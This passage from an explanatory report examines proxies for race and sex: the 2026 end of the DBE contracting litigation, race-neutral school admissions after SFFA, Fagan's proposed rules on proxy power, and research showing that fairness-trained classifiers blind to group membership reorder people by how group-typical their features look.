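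The Kentucky case ended without a final ruling on whether the presumptions were constitutional. On 19 March 2026 the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Kentucky dismissed *Mid-America Milling Company, LLC v. United States Department of Transportation* (2026) because the new rule had already given the plaintiffs what they asked for. The judge lifted the temporary order and refused to approve a settlement in which the government would have agreed that the presumptions were unconstitutional. Minority- and women-owned firms that had joined the case to defend the programme had asked for the dismissal, which preserved their long-term legal options, according to *DBE Litigation Ends* by ARTBA, the road builders' association. Congress has not repealed the statute behind the presumptions, so a later administration could try to restore them.

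The department withheld about 205 million dollars from a rail tunnel between New York and New Jersey while it reviewed compliance with the rule. Work stopped for about two weeks until a court ordered payment, according to Bloomberg Law's *NY-NJ Tunnel-Funding Lawsuit Largely Dismissed After Funds Paid* (2026). In May, leaders of a House committee proposed a bill that would keep the 10 per cent goal and require the department to write objective criteria for disadvantage. States were still working under the interim rule in August.

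Similar programmes were changing too. In 2023 the Small Business Administration stopped using a racial presumption to admit firms to its 8(a) contracting programme. It formally removed the presumption in August 2026, only 60 days after proposing to (Miller, 2026, *SBA Transforms 8(a) Program To Be Race Neutral*). In July a federal court permanently blocked the race-conscious parts of Houston's contracting programme (Curran and Bell, 2026, *Builders need to be prepared for uneven state, federal DBE rules*).

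### Presumption or individual proof

The equal-protection argument for individual proof is that two owners with the same history should face the same standard. Under the presumption, a woman from a rich family qualified without describing any setback if her own wealth was below the cap, while a white man who had grown up in care and could not get a loan had to prove he was disadvantaged. The presumption was also weak evidence about any one person, since it treated a recent immigrant and a descendant of slaves alike.

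The opposing argument is that discrimination rarely leaves the kind of evidence required for a narrative. A bank seldom writes down that it refused a loan because of race, and a contractor who never returns a call leaves no record of why. The owners who suffered the most discrimination may also be the least able to spend 20 hours documenting it. The NAACP Legal Defense Fund's *LDF Comment on DOT Interim Final Rule re. Disadvantaged Business Enterprise* opposes the 2025 rule, arguing that it threatens decades of progress.

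An example shows how the errors trade off. Suppose 2,000 small firms have owners below the wealth cap, and half of the owners belong to presumed groups. Of those 1,000 owners, 700 have suffered the disadvantage the programme is meant for, as have 100 of the other 1,000. When owners have to write a narrative, 60 per cent of the disadvantaged ones do, close to Michigan's rate, and certifiers accept 90 per cent of them. Ten per cent of the owners who are not disadvantaged also write one, and certifiers accept half of them.

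| | Presumption for listed groups | Individual proof for everyone |
|---|---|---|
| Disadvantaged owners certified | 754 of 800 | 432 of 800 |
| Other owners certified | 345 of 1,200 | 60 of 1,200 |
| Share of certificates held by owners who are not disadvantaged | 31% | 12% |

Requiring owners to prove disadvantage individually lets fewer ineligible firms onto the list, but it leaves out 368 disadvantaged owners, compared with 46 under the presumption. Most of the 368 never applied, so shortening the form might help more than making certifiers more careful. The result would change if the presumed groups were less disadvantaged than the example assumes, which is why courts ask for evidence about each group.

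Applicants can fake disadvantage under either method without much difficulty. A presumption encourages doubtful claims of ancestry, like the Boston firefighters' or Taylor's. Owners can exaggerate in a narrative, and those with money can pay someone to write a persuasive one. Two hours isn't long enough to check whether a bank manager was unfair 15 years ago. Objective criteria, such as a record of refused loans or a childhood on public assistance, would be easier to check, though each would miss people whose disadvantage took another form.

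Changing the eligibility test also does not prevent pass-throughs. An owner with a truthful, well-documented narrative can sign for Firm B as easily as an owner who benefited from the presumption. If a main contractor must meet a goal from a list of 277 firms instead of 1,225, each certificate may become more valuable to rent, unless the goal shrinks in proportion to the list.

Rosa (2026) finds in *After Affirmative Action Ends, Minority- and Women-Owned Contractors Face an Uphill Battle* that after states banned affirmative action, minority- and women-owned firms became smaller than other contractors and were less likely to enter the market, but were no more likely to close. Counting closures alone would have missed the damage. Such effects may be harder to detect in the DBE programme, because the 2025 rule also ended the requirement for states to record the race and sex of the owners who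 bid.

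## Pursuing racial diversity without using race: selective admissions in the United States

American universities had to stop using race in admissions two years before the DBE programme had to stop using it. Many universities, and some school boards that run selective high schools, still want racially mixed classes, so they have turned to features such as class rank, neighbourhood and family income, which track race closely enough to change who gets in. They choose a membership proxy on purpose because they have a goal for a group but may not use the group's label.

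### What the Supreme Court decided

The rule for universities comes from the Supreme Court's decision in *Students for Fair Admissions, Inc. v. President and Fellows of Harvard College* (*SFFA*, 2023). Harvard and the University of North Carolina had both given some applicants an advantage because of their race. The majority ruled that the universities' goals, such as training future leaders, were too vague for a judge to measure, that the programmes relied on racial stereotypes and had no logical end point, and that when places are limited, an advantage for applicants of one race is a disadvantage for everyone else. The majority also suspected that Harvard was aiming at fixed numbers, because Black students made up between 10.0 and 11.7 per cent of those admitted each year from 2009 to 2018. The dissenters replied that the racial make-up of the applicants had also hardly changed.

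The court still allowed universities to consider "an applicant's discussion of how race affected his or her life". But any credit for overcoming discrimination must be for the student's own courage and determination. Citing the principle that "what cannot be done directly cannot be done indirectly", the majority warned universities not to rebuild the old system through essays.

Suppose two applicants each kept a family shop open through a hard year, one after racist vandalism and the other after a flood. An admissions officer can credit both with persistence, but cannot lawfully give the first applicant extra credit for the race their essay reveals. Outsiders cannot tell from a single decision whether the officer credited only persistence or also race.

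### How the substitutes work

Texas had to find a substitute much earlier. A federal appeals court ruled against racial preferences at the University of Texas law school in 1996, and from 1997 no public university in the state could use race in admissions. Between 1995 and 1997, Black, Hispanic and Native American students fell from 20 to 16 per cent of enrolment at the University of Texas at Austin and from 20 to 13 per cent at Texas A&M, the state's two flagship universities. The legislature responded with a percentage plan that, from 1998, allowed every student who finished in the top 10 per cent of their high school class to attend any public university in Texas.

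The plan does not mention race, but it depends on segregation, as the Manhattan Institute, a conservative think tank, has pointed out. A state that integrated its high schools would weaken its own plan. In a state with ten high schools of 100 final-year students each, 100 students would qualify. If 300 of the 1,000 students are Black and they fill three of the schools, they get 30 of the guaranteed places whatever their test scores. If they are instead spread evenly across all ten schools, and worse early schooling means that only 4 per cent of them reach the top tenth of their class, they get 12 places.

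In 2010, Chicago replaced racial quotas dating from 1980 with neighbourhood tiers for admission to its selective high schools. Each applicant gets a score out of 100, based equally on an entrance exam, a state test and school grades. The city ranks about 800 census tracts on six measures, including family income, home ownership and adults' education, and sorts them into four tiers with similar numbers of children. At each school, 30 per cent of places go to the highest scorers citywide. Each tier then gets 17.5 per cent, filled in order of score.

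### Texas families who changed schools

A class-rank rule gives some families a reason to prefer a weaker high school. Cullen, Long and Reback (2013), in *Jockeying for position*, examined how many acted on it. They compared six cohorts of students moving from 8th to 10th grade, three from before the plan and three from after. For each high school, they calculated the test score that marked its top tenth, using only the first cohort so that later changes in enrollment could not affect it. Then they looked at whether similar students began to choose schools where that score was lower.

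Some students did change high schools because of the plan. For about a third of the able students in districts with several high schools, the choice among nearby schools could change their chance of a top-tenth place by at least 20 percentage points. Cullen and colleagues estimate that 1.1 per cent of these students changed schools because of the plan, and 5.2 per cent of those who were also likely to apply to a flagship. An early draft of their paper gave a figure as high as 25 per cent, which the revised version replaced with "at least 5 percent".

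The students who switched ended up in schools where the poverty rate was 22 percentage points higher on average. Many had stayed at their neighbourhood school instead of moving to a more competitive magnet school. About 20 per cent of the white students who switched pushed a Black or Hispanic student out of the top tenth. Black and Hispanic students switched at higher rates, but on average they displaced no white students, because the schools they moved to had few white students near the top. Overall, switching made the pool of applicants guaranteed admission slightly whiter.

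This involved a little over 140 students per cohort, so it did almost no damage to the plan as a whole. The researchers treat their estimate as a minimum because they could not observe families who moved house before 8th grade. The incentive also grew after their data ended, as guaranteed students came to take more than 80 per cent of the places at Austin, leaving few for anyone else. The legislature capped their share at 75 per cent from 2010. The families' behaviour was still proxy gaming, even though none of them lied and their children may have helped the classmates they joined.

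### What Chicago's tiers cost

Texas families adapted to a proxy, but a proxy can miss its target even when nobody adapts to it. In *The Efficiency of Race-Neutral Alternatives to Race-Based Affirmative Action*, Ellison and Pathak (2021) used the files of 16,818 applicants for 2013–14 to simulate other admissions rules at Chicago's two most selective schools, Walter Payton and Northside. The table gives their results for Payton. "Low-income" means eligible for free or reduced-price school lunches. The rule in the middle row adds points for race and low income until the class is as diverse as it was under the tiers.

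| Admissions rule at Payton | Black or Hispanic | Low-income | Average score | Lowest score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scores only | 21% | 15% | 99.1 | 97.1 |
| Bonus points for race and low income | 37% | 25% | 98.8 | 94.6 |
| Neighbourhood tiers | 37% | 25% | 98.0 | 89.0 |

The tiers produced the same diversity as the bonus points, with a much wider spread of scores. To measure the waste, Ellison and Pathak divide the extra spread that was necessary by the extra spread that occurred. For racial diversity alone, the standard deviation of scores at Payton is 0.80 with no preference, 1.29 with a racial bonus and 2.71 with the tiers:

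$$\text{efficiency} = \frac{1.29-0.80}{2.71-0.80} = \frac{0.49}{1.91} \approx 26\%$$

At Northside the figure was 19 per cent. Better weights for the neighbourhood measures and data on each applicant's lunch eligibility would have raised efficiency on race and income combined from 28 to 44 per cent at Payton and from 22 to 39 per cent at Northside. Machine-learning models that extracted more information from the data did only slightly better. Most of the remaining loss comes from the ban on using race, and a similar loss arises for classifiers without access to group membership.

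This calculation treats a wide spread of scores as a harm because it assumes that a school teaches best when its students are at a similar level. Ellison and Pathak support that assumption with evidence that scores predict success in advanced courses. But the weaker schools also offer fewer advanced courses, so the evidence can't show how well a student who scored 90 would do at Payton. If that student would cope, the tiers are less wasteful than the 26 per cent figure suggests.

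### Who gains inside the group

The total for Black and Hispanic students does not show how far the Black share fell at Payton. Black students would have received 28 per cent of offers under the old quotas, but they received 15 per cent under the tiers. The Hispanic share went from 24 to 22 per cent and the low-income share from 26 to 25, so the places Black students lost did not go to poorer children. At Northside, by contrast, the tiers raised the Hispanic share from 23 to 29 per cent and the low-income share from 24 to 34 per cent. The old quota there had mainly limited white enrolment, and Asian students had taken up many of the other places.

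Within each racial group, the tiers moved places from high scorers in better-off neighbourhoods to lower scorers in the poorest ones. That resembles the aim of India's creamy layer test, and someone worried about better-off members of a group capturing the benefits might welcome it. But the tiers reflect a neighbourhood's circumstances rather than each family's, so a low-income Black student who scores 96 and lives in a prosperous tract can lose out, while a lawyer's son who scores 90 in a poor tract gets in.

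This happens more often than you would expect from the city's overall poverty figures. Most children in a poor tract are poor, but the few with near-perfect scores may also be unusual in having well-off parents. Tract is therefore a weaker predictor of need among the high scorers who compete for Payton than among children in general. Race lost less of its power to predict poverty among high scorers. For any given share of low-income students, racial quotas would have widened the spread of scores less than the tiers did, even though only the tiers were designed around social disadvantage.

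Giving points for lunch eligibility would have worked better still. It would have raised the low-income share at Payton from 15 to 25 per cent with a standard deviation of about 1.1, whereas the tiers needed almost 3. Chicago could legally have used this proxy for need, but it chose the tiers. Richard Kahlenberg, who designed the plan, explained that schools rarely checked the lunch data, and that parents would have a reason to give false information once a place depended on it. Moving house to change tier is much harder, and Ellison and Pathak found little sign of it.

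### Does it matter why a school chose the proxy?

American constitutional law has long distinguished a policy adopted because of its effect on a group from one adopted in spite of that effect. *Proxy Discrimination After Students for Fair Admissions* (Fagan, 2025) cites a Massachusetts rule that favoured veterans for public jobs. At least 98 per cent of veterans there were men, but the Supreme Court upheld the rule in 1979 because the state meant to reward veterans, not to exclude women. Percentage plans and tiers are harder to classify, since their supporters often say they want a different racial mix.

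Thomas Jefferson High School for Science and Technology, a selective public school in Virginia, used to rely heavily on an entrance exam. In 2020 the school board dropped the exam and reserved places for the best students at every middle school in its area. It also gave credit for experiences such as growing up poor or learning English as a second language. Application readers did not know any applicant's race. Asian American students' share of offers fell from 73 per cent under the old policy to 54 per cent under the new one.

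In *Coalition for TJ v. Fairfax County School Board* (2023), a federal appeals court upheld the new policy by two votes to one. The majority compared groups only under the new policy. Asian Americans were just under half of the applicants and got more than half of the offers, so the majority concluded that the policy had not harmed them. It also found no proof that the board had acted in order to harm them. The parents who sued compared the new policy with the old one, under which their children would have had a better chance of admission.

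Boston's case depended on the same choice of baseline. For one year, the city gave 20 per cent of the places at its three exam schools to the students with the highest grades in the whole city, and the rest to those with the highest grades in each postcode. White students' share of offers fell from 40 to 31 per cent, and Asian students' from 21 to 18. In *Boston Parent Coalition for Academic Excellence v. School Committee for the City of Boston* (2023), another appeals court ruled for the city, partly because both groups' shares of places were still far above their shares of Boston's children. The judges, ruling after *SFFA*, did not think it had changed the law on race-neutral policies.

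The Supreme Court refused to hear the Virginia case in February 2024 and the Boston case that December. Justices Samuel Alito and Clarence Thomas dissented both times. The Court did not endorse the two rulings by refusing to hear the cases, so they bind federal courts only in their own regions.

The challengers' argument on harm is convincing. If a board cut Asian American admissions on purpose, the fact that Asian Americans still did better than other applicants would not excuse it. A group's success rate can also be high because its members are better qualified. The argument on intent is more difficult. Wanting more Black students and wanting fewer Asian American students are different motives, but they can lead to the same policy when the number of places is fixed. Fagan describes the reverse case, in which a college marks down high test scores combined with volunteering because it knows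 East Asian applicants often have both. Most people would call that discrimination, and the challengers want the same standard applied when the favoured group is different.

The schools can answer that every applicant faces the same rule. The new policy in Virginia helped poor Asian American children as well as poor Black children. Before *SFFA*, the law also allowed universities to use race only after they had considered race-neutral alternatives. The Manhattan Institute observed at the time that even most opponents of affirmative action would keep those alternatives available. If an interest in racial diversity made any neutral policy unlawful, Texas would have broken the law by doing what courts had told universities to try.

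### The 2025 guidance and the Duke findings

The federal government has since taken the challengers' side. The Justice Department's *Guidance for Recipients of Federal Funding Regarding Unlawful Discrimination* (2025) covers schools and universities that receive federal money. Under its test, which the law firm Pillsbury quotes, neutral criteria are unlawful if an institution adopts them "with the intent to advantage or disadvantage individuals based on protected characteristics". One of the department's examples of a proxy, cited in Kilpatrick Townsend's *DOJ Defines "Unlawful Discrimination" For Federal Funding Recipients*, is judging job applicants on their "cultural competence". Taken literally, the test would threaten the Texas plan, which legislators passed to restore diversity. The department called its recommendations non-binding, but National Law Review's *DOJ Releases Updated Guidance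 on Unlawful Discrimination* (2025) advises schools and employers to treat them as required reading.

In August 2026 the Justice Department accused Duke University's law school of using personal essays and first-generation status (having parents who did not go to college) as stand-ins for race. ABC News' *Justice Department says Duke Law School illegally considered race in admissions* (2026) describes the department's evidence that Black and Hispanic applicants were much more likely to be admitted than white and Asian applicants with the same academic credentials. In 2024 and 2025, the median admission-test score of rejected white and Asian applicants was higher than that of admitted Black applicants. Duke said it was reviewing the department's letter and was committed to following the law. The department had recently made similar findings against the medical schools at Yale and the University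 of California, Los Angeles, and in June it announced investigations of 15 more.

Comparing applicants with equal credentials provides the stronger evidence, but the results would look much the same if Duke sincerely valued hardship and more of its Black applicants had faced it. *The Goose and the Gander* argues that statistics alone cannot prove a constitutional claim of discrimination, because the Supreme Court has required proof of intent since the 1970s. The department would need other evidence as well, such as emails or notes from admissions officers.

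Investigators could also check whether first-generation status helps applicants of every race. Suppose it raises the chance of admission from 10 to 20 per cent for Black applicants but leaves white applicants with the same grades at 10 per cent. Then the school is probably using it to hide a racial preference. If it doubles the chance for both groups, the school does reward being first-generation, though it might still have chosen that feature for its racial effect. In that case, the reasoning in the Virginia case would probably protect the school, but the 2025 guidance would not.

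The department's findings are accusations, and it said it wanted a settlement with Duke, which could end the dispute without a ruling. Universities may also give up more than the law requires. Calleros argues in *Admissions and Access to Higher Education After SFFA v. Harvard* that they can still assess each applicant's character, even when race shaped the experiences that formed it. *Affirmative Action After SFFA* warns that they may abandon lawful policies because many people think the SFFA ruling was broader than it was.

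### Fagan's three rules

Courts that look for intent have to guess what a committee was thinking. Fagan would instead judge the decision tool itself, by asking whether another tool could reach the same lawful goal with less discrimination. Fagan considers three rules for making that comparison.

Fagan uses a hypothetical bank to illustrate the problem. The law forbids lenders to refuse a loan because of marital status, but suppose divorced people default more often. The bank's model uses two seemingly neutral variables, whether an applicant has changed their last name and how many joint bank accounts they have. Together they explain all the variation in default, half each. When a statistician adds marital status to the model, it explains all the variation and the other two variables no longer add anything. They predicted default only because they revealed who was divorced, so they are proxies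 for marital status.

The statistician next tries military service, which is unrelated to marital status. Fagan thinks the bank should have to switch to a model with that variable if it predicts default just as well and approves even one more divorced applicant. Fagan concedes that such a discovery is unlikely. In the example as stated, it is impossible, because marital status explains all the variation in default and leaves none for an unrelated variable to explain. A bank can make this kind of swap only when default also has other causes.

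The strictest of the three rules bans proxies outright, but Fagan would apply it only to features that match a protected trait perfectly or almost perfectly. In one example, a fifth of a college's applicants come from high schools so segregated that the school's name reveals their race. A college that knows this and still gives weight to the school's name is knowingly using race. The Supreme Court made a similar point in 1993: "A tax on wearing yarmulkes is a tax on Jews."

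When several tools serve the goal equally well, a second rule would require the one with the least total proxy power, meaning the indirect influence of the protected trait. For example, an employer's model recommends 60 men and 40 women when it includes university subject, and 50 of each when it doesn't. If expected profit is 20 million dollars either way, the employer has to leave university subject out of the model. Fagan's remaining rule caps proxy power, perhaps at 5 per cent, and nobody has to keep searching for a better model below that level.

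Both of these depend on measuring proxy power, and one of Fagan's methods has a serious flaw because it cannot detect a perfect proxy. It adds race to a finished model and records how much more of the outcome the model then explains. If the explained share rises from 65 to 70 per cent, race gets a score of 5. But the bank's two proxies explained 100 per cent of default both before and after the statistician added marital status, so their score would be zero. That is the best possible score, and a perfect proxy always gets it because it leaves nothing for the protected trait to add. Fagan also suggests multiplying each variable's correlation with the trait by its importance in the model and adding up the products. This would detect the bank's proxies, though Fagan warns that it can be inaccurate.

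A safer measure is the share of variation in a model's predictions that the trait accounts for, which is 100 per cent for the bank. The next example uses this measure to test the rules on a university that wants to forecast first-year grades. Students of every race do better if they took calculus at school, but Black applicants are less likely to have attended a school that taught it.

| Model | Variation in grades explained | Proxy power for race |
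|---|---|---|
| School grades and test scores | 27% | 4% |
| The same, plus calculus | 30% | 6% |
| The same, plus calculus judged against what the school offered | 30% | 4% |

A complete ban on proxies would rule out all three models, since grades and test scores also correlate with race. Fagan's narrow ban would rule out none of them, because many Black students take calculus and many white students don't. The least-proxy-power rule works well here because it requires the university to replace the second model with the third, which is just as accurate and doesn't penalise students for what their school didn't teach.

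If nobody had thought of the third model, the least-proxy-power rule would let the university keep the second, because the first is less accurate. A 5 per cent cap would require it to return to the first. The rule's effect therefore depends heavily on who has to look for alternatives. Fagan would leave that to the people who sue, provided they can get suitable data, and would have both sides build models and compete on test data neither has seen.

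The rules help least when an institution has chosen a proxy to narrow a racial gap. Chicago's tiers correlate with race, so a measure that adds up correlations would count them as extra proxy power. But at Payton, where 81 per cent of applicants were Black or Hispanic, the tiers raised those students' share of offers from 21 to 37 per cent, which made race a weaker predictor of who got in. A court would have to decide whether narrowing a gap counts as discrimination before it could apply either measure to Chicago, and the parents and school boards in Virginia and Boston disagreed about that.

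## Classifiers trained to equalise outcomes without seeing group membership

A learning algorithm can find proxies that nobody chose, unlike the neighbourhood tiers that Chicago's officials picked. This can happen when a designer trains a classifier (a model that sorts people into categories such as "hire" and "reject") to produce similar results for two groups, but doesn't give it group membership as an input when it makes decisions. The algorithm narrows the gap in results by using whatever other features differ between the groups. Some members of the disadvantaged group can then lose places that an ordinary classifier would have given them.

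*Does mitigating ML's impact disparity require treatment disparity?* (Lipton, Chouldechova and McAuley, 2017) gave the first clear account of the problem and called these methods disparate learning processes.

### Training with the group label and deciding without it

The method has three steps:

1. The designer gives the algorithm past applicants' features $x$, their outcomes $y$ and their group $z$.
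2. The algorithm looks for a score $f(x)$ that predicts $y$ as accurately as possible while keeping the two groups' results close.
3. The designer drops $z$, and the finished classifier scores new applicants from $x$ alone.

In the version that Lipton and colleagues tested, which Zafar and others designed, step 2 amounts to

$$\min_f \ \text{prediction error}(f) \quad \text{subject to} \quad |\mathrm{Cov}(z, f(x))| \leq c$$

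The covariance measures how closely scores follow group membership, and a smaller $c$ makes them follow it less closely. The algorithm doesn't use the p-% rule directly because that ratio changes only when someone's score crosses the cut-off, so most small adjustments to scores don't affect it. Covariance is a proxy for parity, and reducing it does not guarantee equal selection rates.

The method is attractive partly for legal reasons. American law distinguishes disparate treatment, which is intentional discrimination, from disparate impact, in which a neutral practice has unjustifiably worse results for a protected group. A classifier that never receives an applicant's sex seems to avoid disparate treatment, and training it for parity seems to avoid disparate impact. Lipton and colleagues call the technical versions "treatment parity" and "impact parity" because a classifier can satisfy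 both and still break the law.

### A hiring rule that rewards long hair

To show what can go wrong, Lipton and colleagues simulated 2,000 job applicants, about half of them women. They trained on 70 per cent of the cases and tested on the rest. Men had 11 years of experience on average and women had five. Past hiring depended only on experience. With $w$ years of it, an applicant's chance of being hired was

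$$P(\text{hired}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(2.5w-25.5)}}$$

This gives about 5 per cent at nine years, 50 per cent at 10.2 and 99 per cent at 12. Women also had longer hair, which had played no part in hiring. (The paper's printed formulas give the longer hair to the more experienced group, which contradicts its description and is presumably a slip.)

An ordinary classifier selected on experience, so it chose mostly men. The parity-trained classifier nearly equalised the hiring rates by giving credit for long hair, and the women's rate was about 105 per cent of the men's. It rejected several women with more than 12 years of experience, whom the old practice would almost certainly have hired, because their hair was short. It also hired several men with too little experience because they had long hair.

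The researchers acknowledge that nobody would knowingly put hair length into a hiring system. The algorithm also has little else to use, since hair length is the only feature in the simulation besides experience. But real applications contain many features that differ between women and men, and few are as obviously irrelevant as hair length.

### Five women among 43 rejections

The researchers then used the files of about 9,000 applicants to a computer science master's programme at a large American university, covering 11 years. The files included test scores, country of origin, research interests and a verdict from faculty reviewers on whether the applicant was good enough. The programme had admitted women and men at rates within one percentage point of each other, so the researchers added bias by changing a quarter of the women's positive verdicts to negative ones. They trained on half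 the files and tested on the other half.

The remaining features revealed little about sex. Given a random woman and a random man, a model using those features would rate the woman as more likely to be female only 59 per cent of the time. Even so, the parity-trained classifier used this weak signal. It rejected 43 applicants whom an ordinary classifier admitted, including five women whose files looked more like men's. Many of the applicants who gained were men whose files looked like women's.

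Five is a small number in a test set of about 4,500, but the ordinary classifier would have admitted these five even though it was trained on records biased against women. The correction for that bias led to their rejection.

Lipton and colleagues also tried giving each group its own threshold, which openly uses sex in the decision. The table shows women's admission rate as a percentage of men's.

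| Method | Women's rate relative to men's |
|---|---|
| Ordinary classifier | 71.4% |
| Blind parity training | 77.6% |
| Separate thresholds, equally accurate | 78.3% |
| Separate thresholds, less than 1% less accurate | about 100% |

When separate thresholds are set to match the accuracy of blind training, the two approaches hardly differ. More importantly, blind training could not raise the protected group's rate of positive predictions above 77.6 per cent of the other group's, which would fail the 80 per cent rule, while separate thresholds could reach any level. On five public datasets, the gap between the approaches at matched accuracy was mostly larger.

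| Prediction | Protected feature | Ordinary | Blind parity training | Separate thresholds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income above $50,000 | Sex | 31% | 29% | 52.9% |
| Bank customer subscribes | Marital status | 82% | 102% | 100.3% |
| Credit card default | Sex | 88% | 85% | 100.0% |
| Employee leaves | Marital status | 65% | 69% | 100.4% |
| Customer leaves | Marital status | 49% | 84% | 100.2% |

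Blind training made the ratio slightly worse on the income and credit data, and reduced accuracy on the credit data from 82 to 74 per cent. Some of this comes from the approximation in Zafar's method rather than from blindness, so the accompanying theorem is stronger evidence than the table against blind training in general.

### Why separate thresholds are more accurate

Let $p(x,z)$ be the chance that a person with features $x$ in group $z$ has a good outcome. Lipton and colleagues prove that, among all rules that meet a given p-% rule, the most accurate one accepts everyone for whom

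$$p(x,z) \geq t_z$$

where $t_z$ is a threshold for that person's group. A blind classifier that accepts the same share of each group can never be more accurate, and it can be equally accurate only if it makes the same decisions.

The reason is that accuracy depends on decisions in a simple way. If $d$ is 1 for an acceptance and 0 for a rejection, then

$$\text{accuracy} = P(Y=0) + 2\,E\!\left[d\,\left(p-\tfrac{1}{2}\right)\right]$$

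Once a parity target fixes how many people to accept from each group, the best choice is those with the highest $p$ in that group. Any other rule accepts a weaker candidate over a stronger one from the same group.

Suppose an employer has two jobs to fill and wants to hire one woman and one man. The applicants' chances of doing the job well depend only on experience.

| Applicant | Chance of doing well | Hair | Ordinary ranking | Separate thresholds | Blind parity rule |
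|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adam | 90% | Short | Hired | Hired | Hired |
| Ben | 70% | Short | Hired | Rejected | Rejected |
| Clara | 60% | Short | Rejected | Hired | Rejected |
| Dana | 40% | Long | Rejected | Rejected | Hired |
| Expected good hires | | | 1.6 | 1.5 | 1.3 |

With thresholds of 80 per cent for men and 50 per cent for women, the employer hires Adam and Clara. A score that uses only experience and hair can't produce this result. Ben and Clara both have short hair and Ben has more experience, so any score that increases with experience ranks him above her. To hire one man and one woman, the employer has to give long hair a bonus of more than 30 points, which puts Dana ahead of both Ben and Clara. The hiring rates are then equal, but the employer has hired Dana instead of Clara, the stronger candidate.

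The theorem assumes that the designer knows each person's true chances. If the records reflect prejudice, high accuracy may only mean agreement with that prejudice, and changing the ranking within a group might be an improvement. Goethals, Favier and Calders (2024) work out when it is in *Reranking individuals*. A uniform penalty on every woman, like the one in Weerts and colleagues' hiring example, doesn't change how women rank against each other, so a lower threshold for women is enough to correct it. But if managers mark down mothers and not other women, the recorded ranking is wrong and a fair rule should change it.

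This is the best defence of blind parity training, but the method reorders people by how female their features look, which helps only if the prejudice depended on the same features. A woman whose application made her sex obvious may well have faced more discrimination than one whose application didn't. In the admissions experiment, however, the researchers changed women's verdicts at random, so reordering applicants this way did not correct the bias.

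### When other features give the group away

Sometimes the other features reveal group membership completely, so that $z=g(x)$ for some function $g$. Any rule $f(x,z)$ that uses the group can then be rewritten as a rule that doesn't appear to:

$$\tilde f(x) = f(x, g(x))$$

If an application form asks for a title, a classifier can apply one threshold to "Mr" and a lower one to "Ms" without receiving a column called "sex". Lipton and colleagues argue that such a classifier should be no less legally suspect than one that uses sex openly.

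If the other features reveal nothing about the group, the algorithm cannot identify whom to favour, and it may have to accept everyone or nobody to reach parity. The harm to people like Clara arises when the features predict the group, but not reliably.

This gives designers an odd incentive to collect data that predict group membership and nothing else. Suppose the employer adds shoe size to its records, and both women have smaller feet than both men. A bonus of 20 points for small feet puts Clara on 80, ahead of Ben on 70 and Dana on 60. The employer now hires Adam and Clara, so accuracy improves and Clara gets the job she should have had. But although the classifier is never told who is a woman, it uses shoe size as a proxy.

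Extra proxies can also make a classifier less fair. *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* (2025) reports that biased training labels led to more unfair classifiers when the other features predicted the protected group well. If a company adds such features to help with parity and later drops the parity constraint, it could end up with a more discriminatory model than it started with.

### Whether newer methods still do this

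Lipton and colleagues tested one fairly simple method, so a better algorithm might have avoided the problem. Divol and Gaucher (2024), in *Demographic parity in regression and classification within the unawareness framework*, show that it can't, at least for two groups and predictions such as salaries. They prove that the most accurate blind predictor that satisfies demographic parity depends on two things, the ordinary prediction and

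$$\Delta(x) \propto \frac{P(S=1 \mid x)}{p_1} - \frac{P(S=2 \mid x)}{p_2}$$

where $S$ is the group and $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the groups' shares of the population. $\Delta$ is in effect a guess at the person's group. They also prove that the best predictor doesn't, in general, keep people in the same group in their original order.

Neural networks also seem to infer group membership internally. For *Are Two Heads the Same as One?* (2022), Lohaus, Kleindessner and colleagues trained networks on photographs of celebrities for tasks such as predicting whether a face was labelled attractive. The more strongly they enforced parity, the more accurately they could recover the protected feature from the network's last layer. This held in 71 of 72 experiments, although nine of the positive results were weak. They then built a close copy of each network with a separate part that estimated sex, and changed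 that estimate. This changed up to 30 per cent of decisions in the attractiveness network with the strongest parity constraint, while retraining from a different random starting point changed only about 7 per cent. On another task, where parity training had only slightly narrowed the gap between groups, changing the estimate altered few decisions.

Work from 2026 gives a more exact picture of who gains. Generali Lince, Flamary and colleagues (2026), in *Geometry of Relaxed Fair Regression*, derive the best blind predictions when a designer is willing to accept some inequality between groups. In one version, the method pairs people from the two groups and moves their predictions closer together. If $h_1$ and $h_2$ are the ordinary predictions for a woman and the man paired with her, their formula implies that hers changes by

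$$\frac{\lambda d_1}{1+\lambda(d_1+d_2)}\,(h_2-h_1)$$

Here $\lambda$ is the weight on fairness, and $d_1$ and $d_2$ measure how strongly each person's features indicate their group. When the groups are the same size, $d$ ranges from 0 for someone who is equally likely to belong to either group to 2 for someone whose group is certain.

Suppose $\lambda=1$ and two women each have an ordinary predicted salary of $50,000. The method pairs both with men whose predictions are $70,000 and whose features make them 75 per cent likely to be men, so $d_2=1$. The first woman's features make her 55 per cent likely to be a woman, so she has $d_1=0.2$ and gains about $1,800. The second woman's features make her sex certain, so she has $d_1=2$ and gains $10,000. The second woman gains over five times as much because she is easier to classify.

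Generali Lince and colleagues find that guessing each person's group and then applying the matching correction generally fails to achieve parity. Lohaus and colleagues had more success with inferred sex, but sex could be inferred from the photographs in their data with about 98 per cent accuracy, far more reliably than from most application forms. *Surrogate Losses for Fairness-Aware Classification* (2026) also builds the inferred probability of group membership into the training loss for blind classifiers. When the classifier receives the group label, that probability becomes 0 or 1.

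Other research finds similar disruption within groups. Dentcheva and Tian (2026), in *Fairness in multi-class multi-group classification problems via contextual coherent risk measures*, cite evidence that training only for accuracy and group fairness can make individual decisions more arbitrary, so that some may change when a model is retrained from a different random starting point. Goethals and colleagues tested several popular methods for reducing bias and found that some reordered people within each group. *Learning Representational Disparities* (2025) reports that an older method raised many people's predicted probabilities and lowered many others' within the same group, while its new method avoided most of this reshuffling by mainly shifting one group towards the other. With some splits of the data, however, the new method closed the gap by levelling down, meaning that it lowered the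 better-off group's probabilities.

### The legal case against separate thresholds

Separate thresholds would avoid most of this trouble, but American law makes them risky. *Affirmative Algorithms* (Ho and Xiang, 2020) compares them to the admissions system that the Supreme Court struck down in *Gratz v. Bollinger* (2003). The University of Michigan had given applicants from underrepresented minorities 20 extra points on a 150-point scale. Lowering a group's threshold by 20 points has the same effect as adding 20 points to its members' scores. The Civil Rights Act of 1991 also forbids different thresholds by race or sex in employment, and the Equal Credit Opportunity Act restricts their use in lending.

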